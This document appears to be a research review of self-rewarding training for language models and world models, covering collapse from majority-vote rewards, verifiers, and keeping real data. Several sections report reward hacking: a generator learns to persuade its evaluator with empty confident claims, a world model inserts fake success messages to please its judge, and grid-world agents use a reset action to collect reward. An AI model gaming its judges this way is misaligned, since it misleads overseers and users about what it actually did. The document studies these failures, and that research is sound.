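If the majority answer to each question never changed, accuracy would settle at the share of questions whose first majority answer was right. That share is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt, so sharpening explains the early gains well. But sharpening alone would make accuracy level off. Accuracy can fall far below its starting point only if some majority answers change from right to wrong.

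This does happen when a model trains on many questions with the same weights. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority answers kept falling before the sharp drop in performance. Each wrong majority answer made the next set slightly worse. Performance stayed stable when training skipped the questions whose majority answer was wrong, which is strong evidence that the wrong answers caused the collapse. However, this fix requires knowing which majority answers are wrong.

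Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that a collapsing model eventually gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and even across batches. Because its answers always agree, such a model gets the full reward without using the question. Similarly, a frozen video satisfies WorldCycle's closure rewards whatever the actions are.

Shared weights can also help. He et al. used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, the majority answer among 1,024 attempts was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only taught the model to always give its original majority answers, they would have been right only 50.8% of the time.

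Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. In a batch of ordinary size, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own reward. The rest comes from the other questions, so the effect of wrong votes depends on whether they all push the weights in the same direction. Suppose 100 questions each push by one unit towards better reasoning, for a total of 100 units, and 30 of them have wrong majorities that each add an error of five units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 5 × √30, or 27 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 150 units, which is more than the useful push.

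In measurements on five language models, the errors were of the first kind. After correction for sampling noise, updates based on majority votes and on true answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing 30% of the true labels left the direction unchanged, but it was lost when the same share was reversed by a common rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

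These measurements describe single updates, and training on true answers still ended with higher accuracy. They also provide a useful test for world models, whose errors are often shared across examples. If an inverse model accepts any picture with an outstretched arm as "push", it makes the same mistake for every door, and a larger batch does not correct it. The robot world models that predict success after a failed grasp also have a shared error.

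### Persuading a judge

A model's reward can come from its own evaluation of its answer instead of from a vote. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, call this method RLME. A generator writes a solution, and an evaluator receives the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". In the main experiment, the generator and evaluator were the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, so training the generator also changed the evaluator.

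On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The generator's solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer was "the only logical conclusion", or repeated the final answer many times. The evaluator tended to agree with confident statements, so training reinforced the ones that earned the most reward.

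Averaging the verdicts of four judges, the generator itself and three frozen models from other developers, made the reward smoother. Accuracy still collapsed, because most of the judges accepted the same kind of empty argument.

Giving the evaluator the correct answers to some training problems in its instructions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when it had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

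Surprisingly few answers were enough, perhaps partly because the reward uses a logarithm. Suppose an evaluator without the answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a plain correct solution and 0.99 for a persuasive wrong one. The wrong solution's reward is higher by log(0.99/0.9), or about 0.095. An evaluator given the answer might assign 0.99 to the correct solution and 0.001 to the wrong one, making the wrong solution's reward 6.9 lower. Over 100 problems, persuasive wrong solutions would gain 9.4 in total and lose 6.9 if one answer is known, but gain 8.6 and lose 69 if ten are known. RLME does not rescale rewards within each group as standard GRPO does, so these large losses keep their full size.

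A model's checks of its own work can also stay reliable when checking is much easier than doing the task. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution requires search, but checking one requires only arithmetic. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising. A later version of the model, already trained to follow instructions, improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking whether a camera has returned to its starting view is similarly easy, but judging whether a predicted collision looks right is harder and closer to judging an essay.

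### Self-praise in a world model's predictions

The most direct case comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). This world model predicts, in text, how an environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command or what an Android screen will show after a tap. It learned from more than ten million recorded interactions, and its last training stage was reinforcement learning.

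In that stage, a separate language model acted as a judge and scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward was five times the average of these scores. The world model learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge gave these predictions higher scores even though they were no closer to what the environment would have returned.

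The judge here is a separate model, so this is not pure self-reward, but it has the same weakness as RLME because the judge still reads text that the learner wrote. This weakness would also be harmful in use, since an agent trained in this simulator could see a success message for an operation that would have failed in reality.

The Qwen Team made three repairs. First, part of the data came with short programs that checked a prediction and returned either 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score with this result in a ratio of nine to one. If the ratio is a weighting within each reward, failing the program's check lowers the reward by only 2.5 points. Praise that adds three points to the judge's score adds 2.7 to the reward, which would more than offset the failed check. Second, to address this, the team required an exact match wherever the correct output is fixed, as with the contents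 of a file, so praise there doesn't raise the reward. Third, the training software gives the judge only the text that the world model marks as its prediction, so praise in the model's reasoning doesn't reach the judge.

The team reports that training with these repairs was stable, but gives no figures for self-praise before and after, or for each repair alone. Of the five scores, factuality improved the most, by 11.3%, but remained the lowest.

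Two simpler rewards had worked poorly. In one, the judge saw the real response and chose whether the new prediction or one from the starting model was closer to it. Its choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible, and learning was slow. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This barely worked because the judge's verdict was close to random when the prediction was nearly identical to the real response.

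World models that generate video have the same problem. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes robot video models trained on two general-purpose video scores. Some of their videos scored highly even though they showed the robot failing its task. A score for general video quality may not reflect details such as whether the robot's gripper is holding a cup.

### One action that satisfies the reward

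A learner can also change the quantities used to compute its reward. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* with agents in the MiniGrid grid worlds. The agents had no learned world model, so this evidence is also indirect.

Each agent received a reward for completing its task and an internal reward based on four needs: to see something new, pick something up, drop something, and open or close a door or open a box. Each need h starts an episode at 0.5 and falls when the matching event happens. With a weight w for each need, the agent's total drive is

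V = Σ w·h²,

and the internal reward at each step is the fall in V. Metoyer found the weights by an automated search over 120 candidates, choosing among the best for how well they helped agents learn two tasks. With the selected weights, the first pickup of an episode earns 0.16, the first drop 0.24 and the first door 0.10. The total for an episode can never exceed the starting drive, which is 0.64.

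Metoyer then trained new agents on one of those tasks, in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door. Half of the agents had an extra action, unavailable during the search, that set all four needs to zero without penalty.

| Measure | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate averaged over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
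| Internal reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The agents with the reset earned more internal reward but learned far less. They did worse than agents with no internal reward, which averaged 0.286 in separate runs.

Agents could have earned both rewards by pressing the reset and then solving the task, and the formula suggests why they rarely learned to do this. Only the need for new views grows back, so picking up the key and opening the door earn no internal reward after a reset, and nothing guides the agent towards them. Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would. Metoyer tested the reset action with only one selected reward, on one task.

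This result points to a risk for self-rewarding world models whose training can change how they are scored. In the version of SWIRL with shared weights, every update to the forward model also changes the inverse model that scores it. The search did not protect against the reset because it never exposed any candidate reward to one.

### Do early stopping, small domains or a frozen judge keep the gains?

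Since accuracy usually rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. The next table shows how well this can work, using results from Ye and colleagues averaged over nine tests of maths, coding and general ability. For majority voting, they used the version of each model that did best on a validation set with true answers.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote, stopped early | Answer masking | True answers |
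|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Early stopping kept between 75% and 83% of the gain from true answers. Masking, the team's own method, kept more. It still rewards common answers, but the update changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and formatting, not those of the final answer. The model then can't raise its reward just by making one answer more likely, and training stayed stable for as long as the team ran it.

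Early stopping is hard to time because the reward itself gives no sign of a coming collapse. He et al. propose the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the self-generated rewards match the rewards that true answers would give. With settings that speed up collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models. Models that lasted longer also gained more from later training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The measure is therefore useful for choosing a model, but it detects a collapse too late to prevent it. He et al. also say it needs no true answers, although its definition compares each reward with one based on the true answer. The number of different final answers in a batch is easier to monitor because counting them requires no labels. In experiments by Ye et al., that number fell rapidly as performance collapsed.

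A world model has an advantage here, because any recording kept out of training provides true next states for validation. Checking predictions against these recordings catches a general decline, but not errors on actions that nobody recorded. For example, Kieto could detect the battle-game policy's collapses only in real games.

Keeping the domain small worked in several experiments. He and colleagues trained a model on subsets of a dataset for 600 steps each. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. In one run with 32 problems, the majority answer was wrong for almost every problem from the start, yet accuracy on other competition problems still improved. They suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. The model trained on 512 problems ended up about twice as far from its starting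 point as the one trained on 32.

But a small domain is not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, which also has only 30 problems. The majority answers were almost all wrong, agreement among the attempts rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. The two studies used different models and settings, so it is unclear why training on wrong majority answers made accuracy collapse in only one of them. A robot that works in many homes also can't be limited to a few dozen situations.

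A judge that trains with the learner can drift towards the learner's mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how the two can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. Freezing the judge stops it from drifting, but in RLME, Rentschler and Roberts found that a frozen copy of Qwen3 gave about the same results as one that changed with the generator. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma-3 models as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined.

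He and colleagues also froze the votes by recording the majority answer to each of 1,024 questions before training, then made 1,024 updates using only those answers. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero. The test was deliberately extreme, since each update used a very small batch and the recorded attempts grew steadily more out of date. It still shows that training on a reward based on fixed majority answers can destroy a model's accuracy.

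## How much outside information prevents collapse?

In RLME, giving the evaluator true answers to 1% of the problems almost prevented collapse. Whether so little information is enough in other settings depends on where it enters the training loop. The amount needed is easiest to calculate for a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs.

### How variety disappears

Suppose a door's angle after a standard push follows a normal distribution. A model fits a normal distribution to 100 recorded angles, samples 100 new angles from it, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance fitted to n samples is on average only 1 − 1/n of the true variance. With n = 100, each round keeps an average of 99% of the variance, so after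 100 rounds about 37% (0.99^100) of the original variance remains on average.

Now let 10 of the 100 samples in each round be new real ones. If the true variance is 1, and ignoring drift of the mean, the variance v follows

v(t+1) = 0.99·(0.1 + 0.9·v(t)).

It settles at 0.099/0.109, or about 91%. Each round still loses 1%, but the real samples make up for it.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the average loss of variance but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. Rare events can vanish much sooner. If 1% of doors are bolted, a set of 100 generated doors has a 37% chance of containing no bolted doors, and a model that learns only from that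 set may never generate one again.

### Deleting old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues also trained successive versions of OPT-125m, a small language model, each on text generated by the previous version. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Perplexity was 34 after training on real text, and rose by 20 to 28 points when later versions saw no original data. When each version also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly.

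The best-known reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to all the earlier data. Replacement made language models steadily worse at predicting real stories, but accumulation did not. Accumulation also kept the error of a model of molecule shapes roughly constant over eight rounds. For pictures of faces, it only slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses disappeared.

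Their theory, for linear models, explains the difference. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest batch in round k is only 1/k of the data and adds error in proportion to 1/k². The total error stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. In the door example, round k would remove only 0.01/k² of the variance, and the average total loss would stay below 2%. Generating more data is not enough on its own, because if the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's outputs, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

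Accumulating data prevents collapse partly by giving each new batch less weight, which is a drawback for a system meant to keep learning from them. The two papers use different standards for collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, even if the model never fully matches reality. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, and criticizes many prominent studies for assuming that developers delete all earlier data after each round.

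### Diffusion models and robot video

Many video world models are diffusion models, including Ctrl-World, which Guo and colleagues used with their robot arm. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in small steps. It has to stop slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable near the end, so a little noise remains. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this remaining noise makes the model drift over repeated rounds of training, even if it otherwise learns perfectly.

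If a share α of each round's data is real and new, the model converges to a mixture in which a fraction α(1 − α)^(k−1) of the samples have gone through k rounds of blurring. The average sample goes through 1/α rounds, or two when half the data is real and ten when a tenth is. Fine structure disappears first. If a push leaves a door either open or shut, enough blurring merges the two outcomes into one. In theory, stopping closer to the end in each successive round prevents the blurring from building up. The experiments used simple distributions and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, so the size of the effect in video is unknown.

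For robots, most of the evidence comes from a single round of training. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that adding filtered clips from a world model to filtered real data raised a robot policy's average success by 11% over real data alone, though the mixed set was also larger. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) checks generated robot data by replaying it. Average success over seven tasks was 43% when all the data was verified, 33% when 80% was, and 21% when 50% was. This decline is gradual, perhaps because the policy's mistakes did not feed into another round of data.

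### What a filter adds, and where it leads

A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if something outside the model selects the data, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable under such training. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model that learned arithmetic from another model's unchecked answers did worse than the model that produced them, even with 50 times as much data. Its accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier selected the answers.

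In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of an imperfect verifier. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. The digits became clearer with a filter and degenerated without one.

In the long run, however, the model moves to the centre of what the verifier accepts. Suppose a push moves a cup 10 cm, but the model predicts about 8 cm and the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 15 cm. The accepted predictions average more than 8 cm, so retraining moves the model towards 10 cm at first, then past it towards 12 cm, the middle of the accepted range. Yi and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for linear regression. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges to. Early improvement is weak evidence that a verifier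 is unbiased, because a biased one can also improve the model at first.

### Filtering tasks against grounding the reward

In self-play, outside information can determine which tasks enter training or which answers earn a reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two uses separately. One language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, proposed short Python programs and predicted what they would print, as in Absolute Zero. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and printed the same output both times. With the filter off, any readable proposal could enter.

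The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's true output or according to the share of its 16 attempts that agreed. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The team repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems.

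| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
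| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one rewarded for true outputs. Without it, every Python run collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on consistent but wrong answers within about 200 steps. Those rewarded for true outputs failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, for example with the order in which Python listed a set, so a single recorded output was not a reliable answer. Such programs can't exist in the tiny language, and solvers rewarded for true outputs there stayed near their starting accuracy.

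Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the reward. Their results support this for Python programs over runs of up to 700 steps, but a filter for valid tasks is not always enough. The majority-vote rewards that He and colleagues tested led to collapse even on well-formed maths problems. The filter in *Survive or Collapse* also depends on outside information, because it uses the Python interpreter to determine which tasks to admit.

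### How a well-informed proposer can make things worse

When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which make it easiest for the solver's attempts to converge on one answer, right or wrong.

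The proposer's reward may also contribute. Suppose a program prints 15 and all the solver's attempts give 12. The solver gets the full reward for agreement, and the proposer gets the full reward for a task the solver failed. Training then produces more such tasks and reinforces the solver's wrong answers. A proposer that also predicted 12 would get no reward for this task.

Neither explanation is complete, because the same pair of rewards was stable when the filter was on and all the programs were clean. The difference in speed is also based on only two runs.

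### How much can leak through

The team then let the filter admit a fraction ε of the programs it should have rejected, using agreement for the solver and the proposer's own claims. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, then fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The training gap therefore revealed the problem at a much lower ε than test accuracy did.

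The leakage rate ε is the fraction of invalid proposals that get through, so the share of bad data also depends on how many proposals are invalid. If 50 of 100 proposals are invalid and ε is 0.40, 20 of them enter alongside the 50 valid ones and make up 29% of the new data. If the proposer drifts until 90 are invalid, 36 enter alongside 10 valid ones and make up 78%. This kind of feedback may explain why self-play tolerates less error than training on fixed tasks. Pu and colleagues cite a study of fixed tasks in which training with a verifier that gave up to 15% wrong labels kept most of the benefit of using a perfect one.

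In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict filter. The run that leaked 5% from the start did much better, so the threshold probably depends on timing or varies between runs, and a leak of 20% isn't necessarily safe.

The strict filter did best, but learning eventually stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, mostly because few were suitably difficult for the solver. Admitting invalid programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

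### Three checks on imagined robot attempts

*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) compared filters on robot data over several rounds. Its model generates a video and the robot's actions together, so it is both a policy and a video predictor. For a new task, it generates a complete attempt from one picture. A vision-language model then checks whether the video shows the task finished. An inverse model, trained on recorded robot actions, infers actions from the video and compares them with the generated ones. The robot model trains on an equal mix of recorded data and attempts that pass.

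The inverse model is useful because a convincing video can come with actions that don't work. In one example, the video showed a stapler landing on a scale, but when the team ran the generated actions in a simulator, the stapler ended up on the table. The judge accepted the attempt, but the inverse model rejected it.

The table gives success rates with the Cosmos3 model on seven new simulated tasks. The third version replaces the inverse model with a simulator that runs the actions.

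| Check | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 26.9% | 37.9% | 42.7% | 39.6% | 43.7% |
| Judge and inverse model | 26.9% | 58.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 68.0% |
| Judge and simulator | 26.9% | 66.4% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 72.7% |

By round 4, the inverse model had closed more than four fifths of the gap between the judge alone and the simulator. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, as it did with SWIRL.

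Zhou and colleagues also tested the filters on 700 imagined attempts replayed in the simulator. The judge alone accepted 197, of which 63 had failed. Adding the inverse model reduced this to 15 failures among 107 accepted attempts, but also discarded 42 good ones. Training on the judge's selections still helped, even though nearly a third of them were bad. The equal share of recorded data may have prevented a collapse like the one in *Survive or Collapse*, or four rounds may have been too few for one to appear.

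Keeping data from earlier rounds helped here too. When the generated half of the data came only from the latest round, success peaked at 60.5% in round 2 and fell to 53.6% in round 4, compared with 68.0% when it came from all rounds so far. Among robot experiments, this is the closest parallel to the earlier experiments on replacing and accumulating data.

On three new tasks, a physical arm's success rate rose from 20.0% to 76.7% after two rounds and was the same after four. The robot did not have to try any of the imagined actions during training, but few attempts were usable at first, and the first round kept only 33 of the 5,900 it generated. The arm failed every trial with one arrangement of toy ducks, both before and after training.

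A filter can only select from what the model generates. With DreamZero as the starting model, average success rose from 28.5% to 46.4%, but success at stacking three blocks reached only 2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DreamZero may have generated too few useful attempts at such tasks.

### How few human examples steady self-play

R-Few adds a small set of human-written questions and answers to R-Zero, the self-play method that relies on votes. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, used either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a set of 232,000 examples. The proposer sees up to five of these examples before writing a question. The solver trains on questions of medium difficulty, both human-written and generated. The table shows average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

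| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the first 1% of human examples, R-Few scored about one and a half points higher than R-Zero. Part of this gain may come from other changes, since R-Few also selects questions by difficulty and first teaches the proposer the required format. Removing the selection by difficulty from the 5% version of the larger model lowered its maths average from 71.0 to 69.1, a drop of more than half its lead over R-Zero. No experiment removes only the human examples.

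The evidence on variety is clearer. In R-Zero, a measure of how varied the questions' wording was fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps, then recovered mainly because the questions became much longer. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. However, the solver trained for only 100 steps, and some collapses with majority-vote rewards took much longer to appear. Human examples helped most in their own subject area, so a small set may leave other areas unsupported.

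### Comparing the designs

These systems use outside information in different ways, and some use more than one. EVO-WAM, for example, filters its generated data and mixes in recordings.

| Design | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the data before training | A program run, simulation or separate judge for every candidate | The model learns the filter's bias, valid tasks get wrong answers, or suitable tasks run out |
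| Anchor the reward to true answers | A reliable answer for each anchored task | Ambiguous tasks make the reward meaningless, and tasks without answers can still reward errors |
| Mix in real data | Storage and computing for old data, robot time for new data | False generated examples stay in the mix, and rare situations may be missing |
| Accept an update only after a held-out test | Enough real trials to compare versions | A lucky version passes, or the test misses a failure |

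The easiest useful step is to keep the original data. Guo and colleagues kept training on DROID, their world model's original dataset, and added each round's real attempts to those from earlier rounds. But old recordings don't show what a changed policy will do, so new trials are needed too, and a method such as World Action Verifier can help choose them. However, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that adding data a robot has collected on its own often brings modest gains that level off or even reverse.

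Of these designs, only a held-out test leaves the training unchanged. *PlayWorld* found that policies overfit the world model during long training, and recommends a form of this test in which real rollouts determine when to stop early. The difficulty is that distinguishing a success rate of 75% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence takes more than 600 trials of each version. If 20 versions all had a true success rate of 70% and each were tested 30 times, the best-scoring one would typically appear to succeed about 85% of the time.

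The choice of test also matters, because an average score can hide a collapse. In *Survive or Collapse*, when the filter let through 40% of invalid programs, accuracy at predicting outputs fell close to zero, but the average score across a mixed set of tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. An acceptance rule based on that average would have approved the collapsed model. Failures on rare events are even easier to miss. If bolted doors make up 1% of a test, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only one percentage point.
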